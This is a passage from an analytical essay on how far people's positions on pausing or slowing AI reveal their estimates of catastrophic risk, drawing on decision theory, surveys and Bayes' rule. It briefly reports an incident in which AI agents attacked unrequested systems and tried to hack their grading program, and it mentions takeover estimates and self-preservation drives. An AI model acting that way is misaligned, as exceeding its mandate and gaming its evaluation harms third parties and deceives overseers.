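But that follows only if $100 is worth as much to you in the rain as in the sun. Economists use the term state-dependent utility when the value of a result depends on which event happens. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates it with a Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose Mr. Smith is a surgeon, and she wants his expert opinion of her chances. He thinks they are even, but he would enjoy everything half as much if she died. A $100 prize that he wins if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100, or 50, to him, while the same prize if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50, or 25. An observer who assumes that he values money equally in both cases will conclude that he gives her a 67% chance.

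In another version of the story, nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death. He would pay nothing for a bet that pays only if she dies, so the observer would conclude that he thinks her death impossible. His choices satisfy all of Savage's conditions in both versions, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them. A bet on human extinction has the same flaw, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

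Drèze (2018) points out in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* that probability and utility are hard to separate because they affect choices only through their product. Baccelli credits the economist Edi Karni with showing that a person's choices stay the same if you divide their utilities in each state by some positive number, multiply the probability of that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

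The decision rule depends on *p* and *L* only through their product, *pL*. A person should support a slowdown that sacrifices 1 unit of value, adds no risk and halves the existing risk if their *pL* is greater than 2. Someone who puts catastrophe at 3% and its loss at 100 units has a *pL* of 3, and so does someone who puts catastrophe at 60% and its loss at 5 units, perhaps because they expect most people to survive it. Under the rule, they will take the same position on this slowdown, and would do so however much value it sacrificed.

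Economists have found partial solutions. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) showed how to recover probabilities and utilities without assuming that a result is worth the same in every state. But according to Baccelli, any full solution needs preferences that actual choices don't reveal. An observer might need to know which bets Mr. Smith would take if he were certain that the operation had a 90% chance of success. *State-dependent utility and decision theory* considers people who can influence the event. Their choices reveal more about their beliefs, but sometimes only enough to give a range of probabilities.

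All of this assumes that people reason well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, where they study whether an AI system could learn what people want by watching what they do. They describe a person as a set of goals plus a way of reasoning that turns goals into actions, which covers all of the person's biases and mistakes, including false beliefs. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any goals, given a suitable way of reasoning.

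More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person has no goals. And for any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and is systematically bad at getting it.

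A company head who opposes a slowdown may think the risk is low. They may instead think it is high but not care whether humanity survives, or care a great deal but be badly wrong about what a slowdown would do. Most listeners dismiss indifference as an explanation, usually rightly, because most people want to live. But they are relying on a prior belief about people in general. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that no amount of observed behavior can supply them.

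### Assumptions that make the inference work

To get from a position to *p*, a listener needs to assume roughly the following:

- The person means what they say and supports a measure only if they expect it to do more good than harm.
- The listener knows about how bad the person thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the costs of the slowdown, which gives *C*/*L*.
- The listener knows about how well the person expects the slowdown to work, and how it might backfire, which gives *k* and *q*.

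A listener who knows only rough ranges for these quantities can still put bounds on the threshold. Suppose the listener is confident that a person's *C*/*L* is between 0.005 and 0.02, *q* between 0 and 0.03, and *k* between 0.3 and 0.6. The lowest possible threshold is 0.005/0.6, or 0.8%, and the highest is 0.05/0.3, or 17%. The listener can then conclude only that *p* is above 0.8% if the person supports the slowdown, or below 17% if the person opposes it. A supporter could have a *p* of 2% and an opponent a *p* of 15%, so an opponent may be more worried than a supporter.

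Several positions from the same person can narrow the range for *p*. Suppose the listener works out that the person's threshold is 2% for a testing law and 15% for a ban. If the person supports the law but not the ban, then *p* is between 2% and 15%. This works only if the listener estimates *k*, *q* and *C*/*L* separately for each measure.

The assumption about *k* and *q* is probably the most likely to fail. Even people who agree that AI is dangerous can disagree about what a pause would do, as in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate. Most people who sign a letter or answer a poll never say what they think a pause would do.

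### P(doom) usually includes a forecast of policy

A listener who can't infer *p* might look up the person's P(doom) instead. But *p* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody slows AI down, and the P(doom) that people quote is usually their overall probability, which allows for what governments and companies may do. If *s* is the chance of a slowdown, then

P(doom) = *s* × (risk with a slowdown) + (1 − *s*) × (risk without one)

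The risk without a slowdown is a conditional probability, because it assumes a particular policy, while the overall risk is unconditional. Alexander settled on a 20% risk before he considered a pause realistic, and now thinks a good pause has a 40% chance of happening in time. If a pause removed all the risk, his overall figure should fall to 0.6 × 20%, or 12%. He kept it at 20% because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger and is more likely in worlds where things would have gone fairly well anyway. He says his figure without a pause is really a few points above 20% and his overall figure a few points below, but he rounds both to 20%.

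The difference matters more for someone who expects an effective slowdown. Suppose two people both quote a P(doom) of 12% and think a slowdown would halve the risk. With *q* at 0.02 and *C*/*L* at 0.05, their threshold is 14%. One expects no slowdown, so their *p* is 12% and they oppose a slowdown. The other is 80% sure a slowdown is coming. Their 12% must equal 0.8 × (0.5*p* + 0.02) + 0.2*p*, which makes *p* about 17%, so they support it. A campaigner's P(doom) may even be low because they are confident that governments will adopt their policy.

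For the same reason, a person's P(doom) can fall even if their view of the technology stays the same. Someone who read in September 2026 that the heads of the leading companies had endorsed a slowdown could reasonably have lowered their P(doom) without changing *p*.

The listener should also check that P(doom) covers the same disasters as *L*. Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way, for example by a tyrannical regime or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. If *L* includes those outcomes, *p* should be 20% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%, rather than 20%.

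### People rarely calculate this way

One objection is that hardly anyone does these calculations. A voter who answers a poll in a few seconds has no figure for *k*. Some of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported both halting AI development and continuing it slowly, and no single set of values for the five terms would justify both.

Some people would also reject the sums if they saw them. They may think that no company has the right to risk everyone's life without asking, whatever the benefits. Bostrom's simplest model, for example, counts only average years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would refuse to kill 97% of humanity on those terms. Bostrom says that his models don't imply any particular policy on their own. We could increase *L* or *C*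 until the rule gave the answer that people want, but then the numbers would only be a restatement of their position.

The rule is still useful for working out what would justify a position, even if people don't reach their positions that way. Much of it can be applied without numbers. A person who thinks a pause would fail has no safety reason to support one, however worried they are, and the more they doubt that a pause would work, the more worried they need to be to justify supporting it. But the objection does make it harder to infer beliefs from positions. If a voter backs a pause because they dislike technology companies, and has never thought about whether it would prevent a catastrophe, their support puts no bound on *p*.

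## Check how closely positions and beliefs go together in surveys

Surveys can show how common such voters are if pollsters ask the same people about their positions and beliefs and report how the answers go together. Many pollsters report only the totals for each question. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, 55% of Americans wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. If "most" means 60%, the share who both worried and wanted a slowdown could be from 15% to 55%. At 15%, only a quarter of the worried would want a slowdown, compared with everyone who wasn't worried.

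Unless the totals for each answer are lopsided, they don't show whether most people who hold a position also hold a particular belief. Nearly three-quarters of the Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted slow, heavily regulated development, but few thought that AI at the level of human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Most of those who wanted slow development therefore did not expect such rapid progress.

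Pollsters also publish tables that split the totals, but often only by type of person. CBS News (2026) split the answers to a May poll by gender, age, ideology, party, race and education, so the tables don't show how people who fear AI answered. An analysis of a March 2026 poll, CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, does connect a belief to a position, finding that people who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want it restricted. A listener also needs to know how strong such a link is to judge how much a position reveals.

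### AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with professional experience or graduate training in AI. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Respondents chose when "we should build AGI" from four options: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The answers, which Field calls desired timelines, are positions because they concern when people should build AGI, not when anyone will. Respondents also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

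The experts' answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and tended to favor caution.

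Experts who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who would never build it rated it 1.8. Field counts the link between experts' views on when to build AGI and how serious they think the risk is among the strongest in the data. An expert's position is therefore some evidence of their beliefs. But the safety researchers, who were the most worried group, mostly chose "eventually, but not soon" rather than "never", so experts who are very worried don't always want a permanent ban.

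These links are also imprecise. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers move together, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match). Field's diagram of the clusters includes only correlations above 0.25. In a sample of 111, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.07 to 0.42. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI safety may have been the most willing to respond.

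Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew this term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it.

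Some statements that sound alarmed are weak evidence of how large a person thinks the risk is. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. An expert who agrees that researchers should be concerned may think the risk is small but worth some attention.

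### The American public

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, had a much larger sample. They analyzed the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. They combined several questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, into three scores:

- Perceived risk is the average of four answers, on whether AI is likely to cause human extinction and whether it may harm the respondent, people in the United States and future generations.
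- Support for slowing AI is the average of three answers, one on public campaigns to slow it and two on government regulation that does so.
- Support for bans is the average of three answers, on banning AI smarter than humans, the data centers that could train it, and sentient AI.

Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans, both strong for a survey. Support for slowing AI also had a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans, so perceived risk predicted support for bans just as well as support for a slowdown did.

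Bullock and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how well each factor predicts support when the others stay fixed. Age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI together explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself raised those figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. With the other factors fixed, a person whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher (about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale) scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and 1.0 higher on support for bans.

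Among people who saw equal risk, those with more trust in government supported both policies more, and those with more trust in AI supported both less. Two of the three questions about trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so they come close to measuring *k*, the fraction of the risk that a person expects a slowdown to remove. As the decision rule predicts, people who expected regulation to work supported it more at the same level of worry.

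The correlation of 0.60 is easy to overinterpret, though, because the perceived-risk score doesn't measure P(doom). Only one of its four questions mentioned extinction, and the average answer to that question was 3.9, slightly below the midpoint, compared with 5.1 for harm to future generations. Someone who expects AI to ruin the job market could score high without expecting a catastrophe. The score doesn't cover timelines either.

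People who tend to agree with any statement may also have inflated the correlation with bans, since agreeing always raised both scores. For one of the questions on slowing AI, agreeing lowered the score, which partly cancels this bias. Even with all the factors included, 54% of the variation in support remained unexplained.

### From a correlation to a guess about one person

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one set of answers that the other set accounts for. Variance measures how widely people's answers spread. At a correlation of 0.4, which sounds fairly strong, one set of answers accounts for only 16% of the variance in the other.

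Another way to interpret a correlation is to pick two people at random and guess that the one who supports a slowdown more strongly is also the more worried. If both sets of answers follow bell curves, the guess will be right this often:

| Correlation | Share of variance | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.23 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 36% | 70% |
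| 0.64 | 41% | 72% |

Someone who hears a single opinion will usually do worse than 70%. Bullock and colleagues averaged several answers for each score, which reduces the noise from misread questions and passing moods. A standard correction based on how consistent the answers were suggests that a single question about slowing AI would correlate at about 0.50 with the perceived risk score, and at about 0.43 with a single question about risk. At a correlation of 0.43, one answer accounts for about 18% of the variance in the other.

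### Bayes' rule

A listener who knows a person's position usually wants to know how likely that person is to hold some belief. Bayes' rule gives this probability from three numbers: the share of people who hold the belief, the share of those people who take the position, and the share of everyone else who takes it.

Suppose 300 out of 1,000 people hold a high-risk belief, such as that AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. If 85% of them (255 people) and 50% of the other 700 (350 people) support a slowdown, then 255 of the 605 supporters hold the belief. Learning that someone supports a slowdown therefore raises the probability that they hold the belief from 30% to 42%. Only 45 of the 395 people who don't support a slowdown hold the belief, so learning that someone doesn't support one lowers the probability to 11%.

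Now suppose that 30% of those with the belief back a ban, and 5% of the others do. That makes 90 backers with the belief and 35 without it, so backing the ban raises the probability to 72%. Not backing it lowers the probability only to 24%, because most people with the belief don't back the ban either.

How much a statement reveals about a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the statement is if the speaker holds the belief than if the speaker doesn't. The ratio is 85/50, or 1.7, for backing the slowdown and 30/5, or 6, for backing the ban. Multiplying the odds of the belief by this ratio gives the new odds. For the ban, odds of 30 to 70 become 180 to 70, which is again a probability of 72%.

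A popular position can't have a high likelihood ratio for an uncommon belief. Even if everyone with the belief takes the position, the probability that someone who takes the position holds the belief is only the share of people who hold the belief divided by the share who take the position. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control. If 30% of Americans hold the high-risk belief, learning that someone wants AI kept under human control can raise the probability that they hold it from 30% to at most 0.30/0.80, or about 38%.

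The correlation of 0.43 lets us replace some of the invented numbers with estimates. We count the 30% of people who see the most risk as holding the high-risk belief, and again assume bell curves. For the slowdown, we assume 70% support, close to the 71% who supported regulation and the 69% who supported a pause in the Sentience Institute's survey. For stopping AI development altogether, we use the 12% who chose "stop" in the September 2026 CBS News poll and assume the same correlation.

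| Position | Backing among people with the belief | Backing among others | Probability of the belief if the person backs it | Probability if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, invented | 85% | 50% | 42% | 11% |
| Ban, invented | 30% | 5% | 72% | 24% |
| Slowdown, estimated | 86% | 63% | 37% | 14% |
| Stopping AI, estimated | 23% | 7% | 58% | 26% |

A person who backs the slowdown has an estimated 37% chance of being among the most worried 30%, so about five in eight backers would not be in that group. Opposition to the slowdown is more informative than support, since it cuts the probability by more than half. For stopping AI, support is more informative. The estimate for stopping AI is rougher because it combines surveys from 2023 and 2026.

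How common a belief is in a group often matters more than a person's position when estimating whether that person holds the belief. At a meeting where 80% of people hold the high-risk belief, learning that someone backs a slowdown would raise the probability that they hold it only to 85%, using the estimated slowdown percentages.

### Whether positions change when beliefs do

A listener can infer beliefs from a correlation without knowing what causes it. But predicting whether someone who becomes more worried will also start to support a slowdown requires knowing whether worry causes support. To find that out, researchers have to change people's beliefs in an experiment and then ask them about policy.

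Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, come close to this. They surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard by Soares, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Before and after the talk, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies could continue largely unimpeded. This conditional probability is closer to *p* than to an overall P(doom). The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

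So the sense of priority rose along with the estimates of risk. But the survey had no question about a slowdown, and there was no comparison group that skipped the talk. People who have just heard a speaker's case may also feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous survey.

Agreement with the statement was a poor guide to people's risk estimates. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it at least somewhat and 43% put the risk below 40%, so at least 36% did both.

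Field ran a randomized experiment in which each expert read one of four texts. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies. The fourth, a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction. The experts then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Since beliefs hardly moved, the experiment can't show whether positions would have changed too.

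It was also very small for the purpose, since only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. If worry causes support as strongly as the regression by Bullock and colleagues would imply, a text that raises perceived risk by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by about an eighth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting such a small change.

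There is some evidence that support for a policy can change. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, who found that presenting AI automation as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. The effect may not hold for warnings about catastrophe. It is still unclear how much a change in someone's P(doom) would change their position.

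### Groups and individuals

Comparing groups is a poor substitute for measuring beliefs and policy positions in the same people. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected officials in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

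The totals don't show whether the officials who became pessimistic are the ones who came to support regulation. They would be the same if 20% of officials had become pessimistic and a completely different 18% had changed their minds about regulation. Perhaps some came to support regulation just because they noticed that AI had become important enough to need rules.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but in 2023, 84% of Democrats wanted regulation, compared with 68% of Republicans. So although pessimism and support for regulation look closely linked from one year to the next, they look hardly linked between the parties. Neither comparison shows the correlation among individual officials.

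Differences between groups can also create a correlation within a survey of individuals. About ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program. On average they rated "catastrophic risks are overstated" at 1.6 and "we can always turn AIs off" at 1.3, while everyone else averaged about 3.3 and 2.9. These differences alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 between the two ratings, even if the ratings were unrelated within each group.

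If a listener already knows that someone is a safety researcher, the part of the correlation due to differences between groups gives them no new information. They should start from what safety researchers usually believe, then ask how much they can learn from the way this person's position differs from those of other safety researchers. They may learn very little, because nearly all safety researchers see a large risk and so must disagree about policy mostly for other reasons.

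Suppose perceived risk varies half as much within some profession as it does among the public, while each extra point of worry adds the same amount of support in both groups and everything else that affects support varies equally in both. A correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support among the public would then fall to about 0.35 within the profession, and perceived risk would account for 12% of the variance in support instead of 36%.

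### From the public to experts

Experts and the public may also draw different policy conclusions from the same forecast. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for the year by which AI was 50% likely to be able to have experiences such as seeing or feeling pain. The median answer in both groups was 2050. But 41% of the public thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. Similarly, 66% of the public and 41% of the researchers supported immediate government regulation.

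A difference in another belief may explain part of this, since 59% of the public thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI, compared with 46% of researchers. Even so, someone who relied on the public's answers to infer the forecast of a researcher who opposes a ban would probably be wrong.

Even the direction of a link can differ between groups. Among Field's experts, those who knew more about AI safety were more worried. In the Harvard audience, people who had heard more about the arguments gave about the same estimates as others before the talk. Afterwards, their estimates were lower than the others' because the newcomers had raised theirs the most.

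Some links between views hold across groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with Anthropic employees. 39% of the adults and 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the strength of this link was very similar. This link is between two beliefs, whereas a link between a belief and a policy position also depends on what people think the policy would do, and researchers and the public may disagree about that.

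So it is better to use figures for researchers when judging a researcher. The most useful source on their beliefs is probably the survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she has led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey covered 2,778 researchers. On one version of the question, their median probability for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, but the mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Field cites the same surveys for an estimate that roughly 40% of researchers see more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

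Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Suppose the exact figure is 55%, 40% of researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, and the correlation between position and belief is 0.4. The probability that a researcher holds this belief then rises from 40% to 51% if they favor slowing or stopping, and falls to 26% if they don't. These results are rough, because the correlation is a guess and the other two figures come from different years, but they suggest that a listener who knows a researcher's position would still be far from certain about the researcher's belief.

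Interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities suggest why (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. Some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

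## Look for disagreements that are not about the size of the risk

People who are equally worried about AI can disagree about when to slow it down, what a slowdown should achieve, whether a slowdown is possible, whether governments would make things worse, and whose lives count. Any one of these can decide a person's position. A listener who thinks only about the size of the risk will mistake such a disagreement for a difference in how worried people are.

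### When to pause

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They mainly disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Kokotajlo said people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, whereas Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But they agreed that their forecasts are not hugely different and that a serious plan is needed either way.

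The forecasts differ mainly over how far AI can improve without more chips. Kokotajlo thinks there is a slightly better than even chance that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects progress to speed up a lot after that. Erdil has described the same possibility, in which ten years of progress might take six months, but does not think the evidence justifies much confidence in it.

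To see how much the forecasts explain, suppose Erdil shared all of Kokotajlo's other beliefs. Kokotajlo's warning implies that he puts the chance of losing control above 50% if nobody slows AI down. If he puts the chance of an explosion at 60%, and thinks people lose control only if there is one, he must think at least 50/60, or 83%, of explosions would end in a loss of control. If Erdil agreed with that but put the chance of an explosion at 20%, his figure for losing control would be about 17%. That is still well above the 6% threshold for supporting a pause in the earlier example. The forecasts alone would put the two men on opposite sides only if their shared threshold were between 17% and 50%.

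Other beliefs probably matter too. Patel names another crux (a belief that, if changed, would change someone's position), which is how well AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and how much we can conclude from today's AIs mostly seeming nice. If Erdil thinks that only one explosion in five would end badly, his figure falls from 17% to 4%, below the 6% threshold.

A pause can also come too soon. Patel promoted the episode with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Bostrom lists the same problem among the ways a pause could backfire, because people may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful. Suppose the world will manage only one pause, and that it helps only if it comes shortly before the explosion. Kokotajlo, who thinks the explosion will probably come before 2029, would then want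 a pause now, while Erdil, who thinks it will probably come later, would not, even if they agreed about everything else. But if the world can pause more than once, a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 is a good reason to pause now as well as later.

Kokotajlo has argued that the timing of a pause matters. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), he guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, could accept that estimate and still not want a pause in 2026. So their different forecasts may explain most of the disagreement about when to pause, but they explain little of any disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

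People can also disagree about how much a month of waiting achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an extra month of safety research as making the rest of development less dangerous, while leaving the lab exposed to danger from the AI it already has. Suppose the rest of development carries a 20% risk and a month of research would remove a fiftieth of it. Waiting lowers that risk by 0.4 percentage points, so it makes sense if the existing AI adds less risk than that during the month.

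### What the pause is for

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI do what people intend, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano wants the leading labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Algorithmic progress means better methods for building AI, as opposed to more chips.

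We can infer much of Christiano's threat model from this demand. He worries that during an intelligence explosion, a lab might see its models going wrong and want to slow down. But if China could steal the weights or the methods, slowing down would let the stolen copy overtake the original. Someone whose main worry was unemployment would have no reason to end a pause once the weights were secure.

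But someone who thinks AI is easy to control and dreads China getting it could ask for the same pause. To tell the two apart, a listener could ask what labs should do once they are secure. Christiano wants them to be able to slow down, while the other person might want them to go as fast as possible.

You can't tell from Christiano's demand for action now how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within the next year is more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. Kokotajlo sounds more pessimistic, yet both want action now. Christiano wants it partly because security at the labs is poor. If the labs were already secure, someone with the same 10% estimate could more easily wait for clearer signs of danger.

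Summaries of this proposal differ on when the pause should end. Patel mentions only security. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) adds alignment, which means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and describes a pause until both "are ready to handle pushing forward". Requiring alignment as well could lengthen the pause by years. Labs know roughly how to guard secrets, but Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

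The two summaries also give different risk estimates. Mowshowitz says Christiano estimates a 50% chance that things end disastrously if labs proceed as fast as they can. This is compatible with the 10% figure, which covers only the next year.

### Whether a slowdown is possible

Amodei's four essays on AI policy in 2026 show how a position can change while some of the beliefs behind it stay the same. In January, he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. But he also wrote in that essay that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could be one or two years away, and that AI turning against people was a real risk, though theory alone did not show it to be probable.

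He objected that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would keep going. He did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop, since nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a deal. He did think a "slight moderation" was possible, because denying rivals chips and chipmaking equipment would give democracies a few years' lead, and they could use some of it to build AI more carefully.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström concluded that Amodei was arguing for faster AI development. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström called that position abhorrent but praised Amodei for speaking so openly about the risks.

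By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that he had previously favored laws that only made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a law written too early might have missed the real dangers. But Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had since shown that AI posed a serious threat to cybersecurity, and he wrote that "the risks are clearly here". He now proposed mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block models that posed unacceptable risks.

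In September Amodei called for a slower pace and said two things had convinced him. One was that since roughly the summer AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. His worry about a swarm taking over the internet came from this incident.

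He also thought extra time was more useful than in 2023, because researchers can now study how models deceive and cheat. He estimated an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Both things that convinced Amodei concern the danger, not whether authoritarian states would cooperate. He made coordination with those states the last of his three steps, to attempt "to the extent this is possible". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. He wanted a law with speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement.

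If we take him at his word, Amodei changed his mind about how fast AI was improving and how badly it could already behave, but not about whether the world could stop. It is less clear why he went from seeing a slowdown as untenable to seeing it as necessary in eight months. He may not consider the pacing he proposes a substantial slowdown, or he may have become more hopeful about what companies and governments will accept.

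Even an agreement that both sides want may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rivals who agree to pause while computing power keeps growing. Under its baseline assumptions, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if they race and 2.3% if both comply with a 36-month pause. But after two years of compliance, the trailing rival would need less than 6 months to catch up, down from 12 at the start, and the agreement is sustainable only until about month 19. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but someone who believed them would consider a race extremely dangerous and also think a three-year pause unrealistic.

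### Whether government would make things worse

Some people oppose regulation because they fear it could cause a catastrophe. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that people who put P(doom) at 10% had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80%. He doubted that this would last, because rules strict enough to satisfy the second group might cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Ngo wasn't sure how likely that was, but thought it might be likely enough to split the two groups.

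Forethought's objection to the *AI 2040* deal works in the same way, because a danger added by the policy itself matters more to someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% than to someone who puts it at 80%. If strict government control removed three-quarters of the risk from AI but added a 10% risk of its own, the total would rise from 10% to about 12.5% for the first person and fall from 80% to about 30% for the second.

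*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a collection of very short stories in which regulation makes extinction more likely. Its author strongly expects more than one of these problems to occur if heavy regulation passes. A pollster would count the author as an opponent of heavy regulation, and might wrongly group them with people who think extinction is science fiction.

Fear of tyranny can also lead to support for a pause. Wei Dai, another participant in the 2024 discussion, has arguably lived under totalitarianism, and Dai's parents definitely did. Dai thinks AGI makes totalitarianism more likely and supports a pause partly to allow more time to prevent it. Another commenter thought a stagnant totalitarian state would be worse than extinction, and expected regulators to let powerful institutions continue developing AI while everyone else stopped. Both fear tyranny,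 but they disagree about whether AI or its regulation is more likely to cause it.

Distrust of regulators can make a more drastic measure more appealing. Kokotajlo replied to Tabarrok that regulation often misfires, but that a world without any would be in even more danger. He worried particularly about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. He thought some other proposals were better than a pause and more likely to happen, such as making companies tell the public what their internal systems can do. But those proposals are complicated, and he saw the appeal of a pause because it would be harder for companies to corrupt. A listener who assumes that people back drastic measures only out of great fear would miss this reason.

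People who distrust both companies and governments may want narrow rules. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either. He would therefore let the government block models only over the four dangers on his list, with protections against political favoritism.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a heart patient. Waiting might allow a safer operation, but the patient could die in the meantime.

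Bostrom calculates how long the world should wait if only the people now alive count. The table below shows some of his results, assuming that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and that people value each year of life about 3% less than the year before.

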